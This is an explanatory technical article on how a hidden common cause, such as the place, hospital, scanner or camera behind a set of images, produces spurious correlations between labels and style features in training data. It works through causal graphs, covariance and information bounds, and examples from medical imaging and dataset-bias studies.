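# How a hidden common cause, such as where images were taken, creates spurious correlations in training data

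## Labels, styles and places: the background

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between what a model has to predict and some other property of its input. The link holds in the data at hand but can weaken, vanish or reverse in other data. The usual example is a model trained to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The model might learn the shapes of the animals, or it might learn to label green pictures "cow" and beige ones "camel". The color rule works almost as well on these photographs but fails on a cow at the beach.

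The story of the cows and camels is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). That paper cites *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), whose opening figure shows three photographs of cows with the labels returned by ClarifAI, a commercial recognition service. ClarifAI labeled the cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For one beach photograph, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and for the other it returned "mammal" but not "cow". These three pictures are only anecdotal evidence, and the study itself is about wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Retellings have blurred this, and *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) wrongly credits Beery and colleagues with training a network to separate camels from cows.

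The place where each of these pictures was taken affects both the animal and the ground in it, because a country's climate and farming influence which animals live there and what the land looks like. A variable that influences two others in this way is their common cause, or confounder. It is hidden when the dataset does not record it, as when a file contains the picture and the word "cow" but not the country. The place can also be a hospital, a laboratory or the position of a fixed camera.

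### What ordinary training asks for

The label, written Y, is the answer a model has to give. In supervised learning, developers show the model many inputs with their correct labels and adjust it until its answers match. The standard method is empirical risk minimization (ERM), and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) explains the reasoning behind it. Developers want a rule that makes few errors on future pictures, but they can't calculate that error because they don't know the full range of pictures to come. They instead look for the rule with the smallest average error on the training set, the examples used to train the model. They then check the rule on a test set, which they held back from training.

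Training on labeled examples assumes that future examples will come from the same distribution as the training examples. The distribution is how often each kind of example occurs, such as cows on grass, cows on sand or camels on grass. As long as this mix stays the same, it is reasonable to use the color of the ground to tell the animals apart. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, imagines a training set in which 99% of the cows are on green pasture and 99% of the camels are in desert. A rule based only on color would get 1% of these pictures wrong. In a test set where the figure is 80% for both animals, the same rule would get 20% wrong, even though the animals look the same as before.

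Nothing in ERM favors a prediction rule based on the animal over one based on the ground. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) points out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set, and that developers have only limited control over which of them training finds. A prediction rule that relies on a spurious correlation is called a shortcut.

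The usual test set often fails to expose a shortcut because of how developers split their data. They tend to pool examples from several places or sources (a source is a collection such as one hospital's archive or one website), ignoring where each example came from, and then shuffle the pool and split it. Arjovsky and colleagues mention MNIST, a popular benchmark of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the test set resemble the training set, so a link between green and "cow" in one also appears in the other. It also discards the evidence that would reveal the shortcut. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on pasture and 90% in another, the difference shows that the link between cow and pasture varies.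 Arjovsky and colleagues therefore want to keep such subsets apart, and they call each one an environment.

### Core features, style features and the color of elephants

The terms "core feature" and "style feature" come from *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, 2017). A core feature's distribution within a class stays roughly the same from one setting to another, as an animal's shape does across pictures of cows. A style feature, written S, can change considerably in its distribution within the class. Background is the obvious example, but they also list point of view, image quality, resolution, rotation, color and posture. In one experiment, they gave photographs of people with glasses a lower image quality than photographs of people without. The error of a network trained to detect glasses rose from about 2% to 65% when they reversed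 the link, so that the photographs without glasses had the lower quality.

Applying the definition takes judgment, because whether a feature is core or style depends on the task. In a footnote, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen ask whether gray is an integral part of the object "elephant", or whether an elephant of another color would still count as one. They leave the question open, and it has no general answer. Gray is about as dependable as the trunk for a program that counts elephants in a game reserve, but it is a matter of style for a program that sorts illustrations from children's books. Similarly, if the same photographs of cows and camels are used to tell pasture from desert, the ground becomes the core feature and the animal becomes a misleading hint.

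Torralba and Efros (2011) had made a related remark about whole datasets in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. They noted that the idea of an unbiased picture of the visual world makes little sense without naming the observer and the task, since a wandering bird sees a different world from a wandering human.

Statisticians instead call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other, however useful it is in practice. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. Both depend on the phase of the moon, so the brightness of the night would predict the tide fairly well, but lighting up the beach would not change the tide. When they surveyed machine-learning papers on the subject, they found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers objected to correlations that were irrelevant to the task, would not generalize to new data, would not be used by a human, or could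 do harm.

These grounds can conflict. A person who sees a distant brown shape in a meadow will also use the meadow to identify it, so relying on the grass is quite human, but it still leads to mistakes on the beach. For data gathered in several places, generalization is the ground that matters most. Arjovsky and colleagues use it when they call a correlation spurious if they do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Because that is a claim about places where the model has not yet been used, one pooled dataset cannot show whether it is true.

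### How to read a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram of what influences what, in which each node stands for a variable. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second, so if someone changed the first by hand and left everything else alone, the second would tend to change. A path is any unbroken sequence of arrows between two nodes, whichever way the arrows point.

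Take a small theatre company on tour, whose leading man and leading lady usually eat together. Sometimes the restaurant serves them tainted food. The graph has three nodes and two arrows:

his illness ← tainted food → her illness

The two illnesses are connected only by a path through their common cause, with no arrow directly between them, so curing him would do nothing for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) assigns probabilities to this case. The food is tainted on one night in ten. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling seriously ill after a tainted meal and a 10% chance on other nights, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on about 3% of nights, but with these probabilities both are ill on about 7%.

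Two variables are independent when learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. The illnesses are not independent, since learning that he is ill raises her chance of being ill from 17% to 43%. But once the stage manager knows whether the food was tainted, learning about his illness does not change the estimate of hers, which is 80% if the food was tainted and 10% if it was good. The illnesses are therefore conditionally independent given the food. In graph terms, conditioning on the common cause blocks the path that runs through it.

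The photographs have the same structure. If C is the place, Y the label and S the style, the graph is Y ← C → S, because place influences both which animal is in front of the camera and how the ground looks. If those are the only arrows between the three, label and style are dependent in the pooled data but independent within any one place, written Y ⫫ S | C. Researchers can check this independence only if C was recorded, because they need to sort the pictures by place.

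Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen draw a fuller graph, in which an unobserved variable they call the domain influences the label and also shifts the style. The label influences the core features, and core and style together produce the image. The label can also influence style directly, so the two may remain dependent even within one place. For instance, a photographer may step further back from a camel than from a cow, wherever the animals are.

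The arrows run from the animal to the picture because the animal in front of the lens produced the pixels, even though the model works from the picture to the animal. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen concede that the arrow would reverse if the label meant the word a person wrote down after looking at an existing image.

Cows and grass could also be correlated because of how pictures were selected for a database. Chaibub Neto draws the example this way, with no common cause. Arrows run from the animal and from the landscape into a third node, which represents whether a picture entered the database. A node where two arrows meet is called a collider. Unlike a common cause, it blocks the path between the two variables until its value is fixed, which opens the path. A database fixes the value because it contains only the pictures that were selected. If its cows came from organic farms in France and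 its camels from Middle Eastern deserts, landscape color and animal are strongly correlated. The correlation is weaker if the cows came from the grasslands of semi-arid Africa, which turn beige in the dry season, and the camels from the Sahara.

Arjovsky and colleagues also attribute the correlation between cows and green pasture to selection. The selection and common-cause accounts are more compatible than their two graphs suggest, because geography determines which animals and terrain occur together in a country, while the collector chooses which countries the dataset draws on.

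### From Reichenbach to dataset bias

The theatre company example comes from the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach. His unfinished book *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956, contains what philosophers now call the principle of the common cause. Hofer-Szabó's *The Common Cause Principle* quotes the short form: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause". For example, if both lamps in a room go out at once, people look for a blown fuse.

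In full, the principle says that when two events occur together more often than chance would predict, either one causes the other or some earlier event causes both. If an earlier event causes both, the correlation must disappear once we fix whether that event occurred. Reichenbach called this "screening off", which is the same as conditional independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when there are several common causes, fixing one of them is not enough. For example, sorting photographs by country will not remove the link between animal and background if the season also influenced both.

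Philosophers have found cases that challenge the common cause principle, and some of the hardest come from quantum mechanics. In Elliott Sober's example, sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so high values of one go with high values of the other, even though the two need not share a cause. The usual reply is that successive years are not independent draws from a stable distribution, so the pattern is not a true probabilistic correlation. A link can also arise by coincidence in a small sample. More data tends to remove a coincidental link, but not one produced by a common cause if the new pictures come from the same places in the same proportions.

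*How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) retells a legend about an American military project to recognize tanks. In the story, the photographs with tanks were taken on days with different weather from those without, and the model learned to tell them apart by the sky.

Torralba and Efros measured dataset bias by training a simple classifier to name which of twelve well-known datasets an image came from, using 1,000 images from each. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. To test whether this was only because the datasets covered different subjects, they repeated the experiment on cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. The classifier was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the datasets evidently differed in more than their subjects. They attributed these biases to which images the makers selected, how photographers framed things and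 how annotators used words, but did not describe them in terms of common causes.

The causal vocabulary came from a separate line of work. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, argued that it matters whether a model predicts an effect from its cause or a cause from its effect. An image classifier does the latter when it infers the animal from the picture. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) presented Reichenbach's three explanations to machine-learning readers and connected them with data that change between training and use. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen apply the principle to a well-known correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its Nobel prizes, where national wealth is a plausible common cause. They warn that, without background knowledge or further assumptions, observing the two variables cannot show which of the three explanations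 is true. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024) adds a fourth explanation, unseen selection, which is the mechanism in Chaibub Neto's graph.

By the time Arjovsky and colleagues used the example of cows, the two lines of work had merged, and researchers were treating where the data came from as a question about causes. This research has since spread beyond images. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tests their method on text, using training sets in which the strength of the spurious correlation differs between environments.

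## How a shared cause makes label and style dependent

When place influences both the animal in a photograph (the label) and the ground beneath it (the style), the two are correlated across photographs pooled from different places, even if neither affects the other. The strength of the correlation depends on how much the label and style vary between places and on how many photographs come from each place.

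Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pictures from each of two countries, and every picture shows either a cow or a camel. In the pasture country, 90% of the pictures show a cow and 95% have a green background. In the dry country, 10% show a cow and 5% have a green background. Within each country, cows and camels are equally likely to stand on green ground. The pictures then divide up like this:

| | Cow, green | Cow, beige | Camel, green | Camel, beige |
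|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasture country | 855 | 45 | 95 | 5 |
| Dry country | 5 | 95 | 45 | 855 |
| Pooled | 860 | 140 | 140 | 860 |

In the pasture country, 855 of the 900 cows and 95 of the 100 camels have a green background, which is 95% of each. The correlation between animal and background is therefore zero there, as it is in the dry country. When the data from both countries are pooled, the correlation is 0.72 on a scale from −1 to 1, and 86% of the pictures with a green background show a cow.

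Pooling hides the country where each picture was taken without changing the pictures. The background then becomes a clue to the country, and therefore to the animal.

### The covariance formula

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the rule for turning a causal graph into probabilities: multiply together the probability of each variable given its direct causes. In the graph Y ← C → S, the place C is the only direct cause of both the label Y and the style S, so

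P(c, y, s) = P(c) P(y | c) P(s | c)

where the small letters stand for particular values, such as "dry country", "cow" and "green". If the dataset does not record the place, it shows only how often each label occurs with each style. That is the sum over all places:

P(y, s) = Σ P(c) P(y | c) P(s | c)

For a cow on green ground, the sum is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.43. If animal and background were independent in the pool, the probability would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The difference of 0.18 is the covariance of Y and S when a cow and a green background are coded as 1 and a camel and a beige background as 0.

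A standard identity, the law of total covariance, splits any covariance into a part within places and a part between them:

Cov(Y, S) = E[Cov(Y, S | C)] + Cov(E[Y | C], E[S | C])

Here E means an average, so E[Y | C] is the share of cows in a place and E[S | C] the share of green backgrounds. The within-place part is zero if label and style are independent given the place. Only the between-place part is left, and it is positive when the places with more cows are also the greener ones. For two places, with a share p of the pictures coming from one of them, it becomes

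Cov(Y, S) = p(1 − p) × (difference in cow share) × (difference in green share)

In the example, this is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.18. For the touring actors, whose chance of illness rises by 0.7 after a tainted meal, it is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.044, which is the extra share of nights when both are ill.

Because the two differences are multiplied, the link disappears if either is zero. If cows made up half the pictures in each country, the background would not predict the animal, however different the landscapes were. The same would be true if the two countries were equally green.

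Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of Y and S gives the correlation. With only two places, it is the product of two other correlations:

corr(Y, S) = corr(Y, C) × corr(C, S) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

Neither factor can be larger than 1, so the animal is never more strongly correlated with the background than with the country.

With more than two places, each pair of places adds a product of differences to the covariance, weighted by the two places' shares of the pictures. Suppose the dataset gains 1,000 pictures from a semi-arid ranching country, where 90% of the pictures show cows but only 5% are green. This country has the same share of cows as the pasture country and the same share of green as the dry one, so neither new pair adds anything to the covariance. The correlation falls to 0.35. A picture with a green background still shows a cow with probability 0.86, but a beige background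 now gives almost no information, since about half of the beige pictures show cows. With other combinations of places, positive and negative contributions can cancel completely.

### How much the style can reveal

Covariance can miss a dependence when the label or the style has many possible values, such as breeds of cattle or kinds of terrain. Mutual information, written I(Y;S), measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, and is zero only if they are independent. Its unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. When place is the only connection between label and style,

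I(Y;S) ≤ min(I(Y;C), I(C;S))

To see why, add up what place and style together reveal about the label, in two different orders:

I(Y;C) + I(Y;S | C) = I(Y;S) + I(Y;C | S)

The term I(Y;S | C) is zero because, once the place is known, the style gives no further information about the label. Since I(Y;C | S) cannot be negative, I(Y;S) is at most I(Y;C). Swapping label and style in the same argument shows that I(Y;S) is also at most I(S;C). In the example, the country provides 0.53 bits about the animal and 0.71 bits about the background, while the background provides 0.42 bits about the animal.

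The bound still holds if S stands for many style features at once. The color of the ground, the light, the plants and the camera might together identify the country almost perfectly, but they cannot give more information about the animal than the country does. In the example, a model that used only style could be right at most 90% of the time.

### Changing the mix of places

The correlation depends on the proportions in which the places enter the dataset, even when nothing in the places themselves changes. For the pasture country and the dry country, the formula gives these values:

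| Share of pictures from the pasture country | Correlation | P(cow given green) | P(cow given beige) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In this example, the link is strongest when the two countries contribute equally and disappears when all the pictures come from one of them. A single number can miss part of the change. Going from an equal mix to 90% pasture barely changes the chance that a picture with a green background shows a cow, but it more than doubles that chance for a beige one.

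Changing the mix of these two countries cannot make the correlation negative, because p(1 − p) is never negative. To reverse the correlation, the images must come from different places, or the existing places must change. If a drought cut the share of green pictures in the pasture country from 95% to 5%, the two countries would look alike and the correlation would vanish, even though the animals had not moved. If one country had 90% cows and 5% green pictures, and the other had 10% cows and 95% green pictures, the correlation would be −0.72.

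*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* simulates this kind of reversal in text. A coin flip sets a hidden variable U, which influences the label. A second variable takes the opposite value from U with probability a and otherwise matches it. This second variable determines which misleading feature the researchers insert into the text. They set a to 0.01 and 0.10 in the two training environments and to 1 in the test. The style difference between the two values of U is 1 − 2a, so it goes from 0.98 and 0.80 in training to −1 in the test. The relation between U and the label stays the same throughout.

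### Two published graphs

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, apply the common-cause graph to the cows and camels. Their hidden cause, for example the country, influences both the animal and what they call the domain, which in this case is the landscape. The animal determines features such as shape, the landscape determines features such as color, and these features together produce the image. The path between label and style is

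animal ← country → landscape → background color

Ilse and colleagues note that in Switzerland you are more likely to see a cow on green pasture than a camel or a desert. To break the link between animal and landscape by intervention, someone would have to set the landscape directly, for instance by physically moving a cow to a desert. This removes the causal arrow from country to landscape, so the landscape no longer predicts the animal. They stress that such an intervention has to happen in the world, before the picture is taken. Their own method tries to imitate it by altering the images.

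The graph also implies that researchers can remove the dependence without recording the country. Landscape lies between country and color, so if they grouped the pictures by landscape, animal and color would be independent within each group.

In the graph by Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, the single unobserved domain takes the place of both the country and the landscape. Its effect on the style is a random shift:

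style = f(label, identity, noise) + shift

Identity means the particular object or person in the picture. For a style feature measured as one number, such as brightness, the covariance with the label therefore has two parts:

Cov(label, style) = Cov(label, f) + Cov(label, shift)

The part with the shift comes from the common cause, and the part with f comes from the direct effects of label and identity. If a new camera changes only the shift, the part with f doesn't change.

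Sorting the pictures by place removes the link between animal and color under Ilse and colleagues' graph, but some of the link can remain under Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's. Their training penalty does not require knowing the place, because it compares pictures that share a label and an identity.

Both graphs are assumptions about how images arise. *All-in-One Image Restoration via Causal-Deconfounding Wavelet-Disentangled Prompt Network* (2026) instead tests for a hidden common cause, in a study of repairing images degraded by, for example, rain or haze. The researchers ran FCI, an algorithm that infers possible causal graphs from patterns of independence and allows for hidden variables. It returned a double-headed arrow between the type of degradation and the content of the image, which indicates a hidden common cause. They then looked for relations that stayed stable across environments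 and concluded that the environment was the most plausible common cause. If the assumptions of both methods hold, these results support the common-cause account for their data.

### When label and style also depend on each other within a place

Castro and colleagues point out that leaving an arrow out of a graph is a strong assumption. The cow example has no arrow between animal and background. But suppose that in both countries cows tend to graze near water, where the ground is greener. In the dry country, 25 of the 50 green pictures might then show cows, compared with 75 of the 950 beige ones, which gives a covariance of 0.02. If the covariance in the pasture country is the same, the pooled covariance rises from 0.18 to 0.20 and the correlation from 0.72 to 0.80.

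Sorting by country now removes only the 0.18. The remaining 0.02 could come from cows seeking out grass everywhere, in which case that part of the link is not spurious and will also hold in new countries. It could equally come from a second common cause, such as the season.

The dependence within each place can even have the opposite sign from the dependence in the pooled data. Suppose none of the dry country's 50 green pictures show cows, while 100 of its 950 beige ones do. In the pasture country, 850 of the 950 green pictures and all 50 beige ones show cows. Green is then evidence against a cow in each country. But in the pooled data, 85% of the green pictures and only 15% of the beige ones show cows, so green is strong evidence for a cow. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

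### Selection and label-generated style

The pooled counts of 860, 140, 140 and 860 could also have arisen without any influence from the country. For example, a zoo might have equal numbers of cows and camels, and its keepers might lay turf in 86% of the cow enclosures and sand in 86% of the camel enclosures. One picture of each enclosure would give the same proportions. Here the animal determines the background, so the style is label-generated.

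Or imagine a large archive in which animal and background are unrelated and all four combinations are equally common. A picture editor keeps 86% of the typical images (cows on green and camels on beige) and 14% of the others. The published collection again has the same proportions, but now because of the editor's selection. A table of labels and backgrounds is identical in all three cases.

The mechanisms respond differently when conditions change. If 90% of the pictures come from the pasture country, cows make up 82% of the total, and the probability that a green picture shows a cow is 0.90. If the zoo acquires cows until they also make up 82%, the probability is 0.97, because the keepers still furnish each enclosure according to the animal in it. If the editor leaves and the archive publishes everything, the probability falls to 0.50.

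Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) give text examples of these changes in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. In their example of a common cause, people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothing, and readers of book reviews are also quicker to mark a review as helpful. Positive wording is therefore correlated with helpfulness, and the correlation changes if books are rare in the training data but common where the model is used. Their example of selection is a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, genre predicts the rating in the dataset, but this link changes once the model has to rate every film.

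Test datasets often generate style from the label because they are easy to build that way. In Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from handwritten digits, the color depends on the label. The two agree 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that this differs slightly from their common-cause graph. Separating the two countries removed the link between label and style, whereas separating the two training environments leaves the link in place but shows that its strength varies.

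Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen discuss a less artificial case from a 2017 study by Kuehlkamp and colleagues. Programs that predicted a person's gender from a picture of the iris relied heavily on mascara, which makes the eyelashes thicker and darker, and their accuracy dropped on pictures without cosmetics. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen call this a confounding effect, but in causal terms mascara is closer to a label-generated style, because gender influences who wears it.

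Other papers also use the word "confounder" loosely. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses it for the hospital in a set of tissue images deliberately skewed so that hospital and tumor are correlated. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses it for the opacity of a watermark added to portraits, which is a style feature and not a common cause. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) write in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* that spurious correlations often come from confounders, but in their toy graph one label directly causes the other. Intervening on the affected label removes that dependence.

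### The same structures in medical images

In medicine the place is often a hospital, and the style includes traces of its scanners. Castro and colleagues list five ways in which two medical datasets can differ:

| Type of shift | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | the patients' anatomy | age, diet or genetics |
| Annotation | how people label the same image | experience of the annotators |
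| Prevalence | how common each label is | ratio of patients to healthy controls |
| Manifestation | how a disease appears in the body | different physical signs of the same disease |
| Acquisition | how the anatomy is turned into an image | scanner, resolution or protocol |

Population and annotation shift apply to tasks where the image causes the label, as when a radiologist outlines a tumor on a scan. Prevalence and manifestation shift apply where the label causes the image, as when a laboratory test has confirmed the disease. Acquisition shift can affect either kind of task.

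In the cow example, prevalence shift and acquisition shift occur together. If one hospital treats more cancer patients and also uses a different scanner, traces of the scanner predict cancer in the pooled images. Neither difference alone would produce this link. Castro and colleagues imagine a model trained on research brain scans, mostly of older patients and made with a strong 3-tesla scanner. Clinics will use the model with ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners. The age difference also changes how common each tumor type is, so pooling scans from both settings could link image quality to tumor type.

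They treat selection separately because it concerns how the data were gathered, not how they were generated. Random selection causes no bias. Selection based only on the image, such as discarding blurred scans, does not change the probability of each label given the image. Selection based only on the label, such as admitting patients with a certain disease, does not change how each class looks. A new spurious association can appear when selection depends on both, as it may in a curated benchmark. Their example of biased selection is a set of skin images with biopsy results. Doctors order a biopsy only if a lesion looks suspicious, so the set does not represent pigmented lesions in general.

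*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) examines how a model comes to use information about a patient's group, such as age, sex or location. If patients are grouped by location and the locations use different machines, scanner artifacts are the style. The paper distinguishes three disparities, each of which can come from a direct causal influence or from selection.

In a prevalence disparity, the disease is more common in one group. When the groups are locations, this gives the same graph as the cows and camels example. In an annotation disparity, the group affects how patients are labeled. One example is a language model that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and works better in English than in Spanish. If two locations use different languages and different scanners, scanner artifacts then predict labeling errors, even if the disease is equally common in both places.

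In a presentation disparity, the same disease looks different in different groups. For instance, hospitals in one area may refer patients for ultrasound later in their illness than hospitals elsewhere do. This is a more serious problem for the distinction between core and style, because the signs of the disease no longer have a stable relation to the label.

Jones and colleagues illustrate each disparity with two examples, one where a model should use the link and one where it should ignore it. Older people have a higher risk of Alzheimer's disease, so a model may reasonably use signs of age in a brain scan. In a set of skin images, race may be linked to disease only because some groups have less access to a dermatologist. Jones and colleagues argue that the two examples in each pair cannot be distinguished using data alone. They suggest asking whether the link would still exist where the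 model will be used.

### Why the mechanism matters

A model free of the shortcut should give answers that are unrelated to the background among pictures of the same animal. Across all pictures, its answers can still correlate with the background. In the cow example, a model that recognized every animal perfectly from its shape would give answers that correlate 0.72 with green, because cows are more common in the green country.

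Veitch and colleagues prove that an ideal model, whose answer would not change if only the style changed, meets this requirement whenever the label produces the input. This holds whether the spurious link comes from a common cause or from selection. The source of the link matters when the input produces the label, as when people read a review and then vote on whether it was helpful. If the link comes only from a common cause, the ideal model's answers are independent of the style across all examples. If it comes only from selection, they are independent of the style among examples with the same label, provided the link is purely spurious.

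*Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) extends this to datasets in which several style features vary at once. It proves that no single independence requirement is right for all the mechanisms. In an experiment with photographs of toys, the researchers made the lighting depend on the type of toy, so the style was label-generated. The requirement that fitted this structure gave 85.4% accuracy under new conditions, while three that did not fit it gave between 72.7% and 79.7%. Ordinary training gave 65.5%, so even a wrong requirement helped at first. But when the researchers enforced a wrong one more strongly, accuracy fell below 40%.

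*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* reports that a single method outperformed ordinary training on all three mechanisms in each of three text datasets. This is consistent with the proof by Kaur and colleagues, which concerns finding the best possible model, because outperforming ordinary training is a weaker result. The text experiments also kept the class proportions balanced and varied the strength of the shortcut between environments, both of which favor the method.

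Researchers can sometimes identify the mechanism from the data. Kaur and colleagues give a test that applies when the dataset records the environment and all the relevant style features, and all the features linked to the label arose in the same way. If the label is independent of the environment once those features are fixed, the link comes from selection. A further independence test distinguishes style caused by the label from style that shares a common cause with it. The test fails if the core features also vary with the environment, for example because one hospital sees more women than another. Researchers then have to specify the mechanism themselves.

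Chen (2026), in *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding*, encounters the same problem in programs that edit images, for instance by changing a person's apparent age. When a hidden cause affects both the attribute and the image, several causal models can fit the same images but predict different outcomes for the same edit. Chen's method therefore produces a range of possible results. For medical datasets, Castro and colleagues recommend finding out how the images were collected and labeled before drawing the causal graph.

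## How a place leaves its mark on the images taken there

In the two-country example, place influenced style only through the color of the ground. Real images carry many marks of their origin. Some are in the scene, and others come from the camera, the way the subject was prepared, or the software that saved the file. Many are too faint for people to notice.

### From the scene to the file

A camera trap is a camera fixed in one spot that takes a picture when something moves, so all its pictures share a background and a viewpoint. Beery and Bondi (2021), in *Can poachers find animals from public camera trap images?*, investigated how much such a background reveals about a camera's location. They chose one of 100 cameras at the Mpala Research Centre in Kenya for its recognizable surroundings, which included reddish soil and a large rock. Starting with only the pictures and the name of the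 reserve, they searched satellite and elevation data for red ground near a steep change in height. This cut the search area from about 200 square kilometers to about 2, though a camera in dense undergrowth might be much harder to find.

The light in an image also gives clues to where it was taken. From pictures taken at sunrise and sunset, Beery and Bondi worked out that the camera faced roughly south-southeast, and they note that the times of sunrise and sunset help to narrow down the latitude. Images also vary with the season, so two cameras standing side by side would take different pictures if one ran only in the dry months and the other only in the wet ones.

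The camera leaves traces in an image even when the scene stays the same. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They tested 47 visual encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar images should get similar embeddings. The task was to match a photo from one type of camera to its counterpart from the other type in a collection of photos. Every encoder did worse when the rest of the collection came from the same type of camera as the first photo, and one fell from almost perfect to below 85%.

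In another test, the researchers blacked out the central 95% of each photo so the encoders could not recognize the subject. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the camera's manufacturer from the embeddings. With nine manufacturers, guessing would be right 11% of the time. The classifier's accuracy was above 20% for every encoder trained to match images with text, and above 30% for some. The test photos came from different photographers than the training photos, so the classifier could not succeed by recognizing a photographer's habits.

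Software adds further traces when it saves, sharpens or resizes a picture. JPEG compression, for example, makes files smaller by discarding fine detail. Ramos and colleagues processed photos at six levels of compression, and the best encoders retained enough information to identify the level more than 80% of the time. If a website compresses all its pictures the same way, those pictures share a trace regardless of their subject.

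### Three X-ray machines in two hospitals

Hospital X-rays often contain visible marks such as metal markers, but the machine also affects every pixel. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, tried to separate the effects of the hospital, the image processing and the detector's response function. The response function relates pixel values to the strength of the X-rays reaching the detector. It is logarithmic in the Fujifilm and Carestream machines they studied and linear in the General Electric machine.

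Researchers trained a network to tell COVID-19 patients from healthy people, using 300 chest X-rays from a Fujifilm machine in one Spanish hospital. They then tested it on four sets of 94 images. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen COVID-19 patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

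| Test images | What changed from the row above | Fall in AUC | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital, Fujifilm | – | – | – |
| Second hospital, Fujifilm | hospital | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| Second hospital, Carestream | image processing | 0.091 | 0.189 |
| Second hospital, General Electric | processing and response function | 0.146 | 0.335 |

The network did no better than guessing on the General Electric images. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues conclude that the response function is probably the most important obstacle. Their experiment can't quite establish this, because the General Electric machine also processes images differently from the Carestream. The test sets also contained different patients, and each set was small.

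They also grouped the test images by the features the network had extracted, without using any labels. The images fell into three clusters, one for each make of machine. Fujifilm images from the two hospitals were mixed together, as were images of sick and healthy patients. The clusters remained when the researchers cropped out the metal markers, so the clustering did not depend on the markers.

When the researchers replaced about a third of the 300 training images with images from a second machine, made by General Electric, the AUC on Fujifilm images from the first hospital fell by 0.05 to 0.08, depending on which Fujifilm-only network they used for comparison. The network may have done worse partly because it had fewer Fujifilm images to learn from.

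### Naming the dataset

Another way to look for traces is to train a model to identify an image's origin. Torralba and Efros did this in 2011 with the twelve-dataset test described earlier. Accuracy was still rising at the largest training set they tried. They could see some of the differences themselves in the cropped pictures of cars. Side views were especially common in Caltech-101, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe.

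Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with much larger collections from the web. Their main test used YFCC, a set of Flickr photos; CC, a set of captioned images from across the internet; and DataComp, which draws on a public archive of web pages. These datasets differ by source rather than place, and each has its own contributors and its own way of selecting and storing images. After training on a million images from each, a network named the right dataset for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, even with unlimited time to browse the training images. A network with only 7,000 adjustable parameters, compared with 27 million in the main one, still reached 72.4%.

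As a control, Liu and He divided YFCC at random into three parts and trained a network to tell the parts apart. It could memorize up to 10,000 training images per part, but on new images it was right only 33% of the time. The high accuracy on the real datasets therefore came from differences between them.

Researchers disagree about what those differences are. Liu and He suspected traces of compression or color processing, so they degraded all the images and trained again. Accuracy was still at least 78% with blurred images and 78.4% with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They took this as evidence that the network was using more than these low-level traces.

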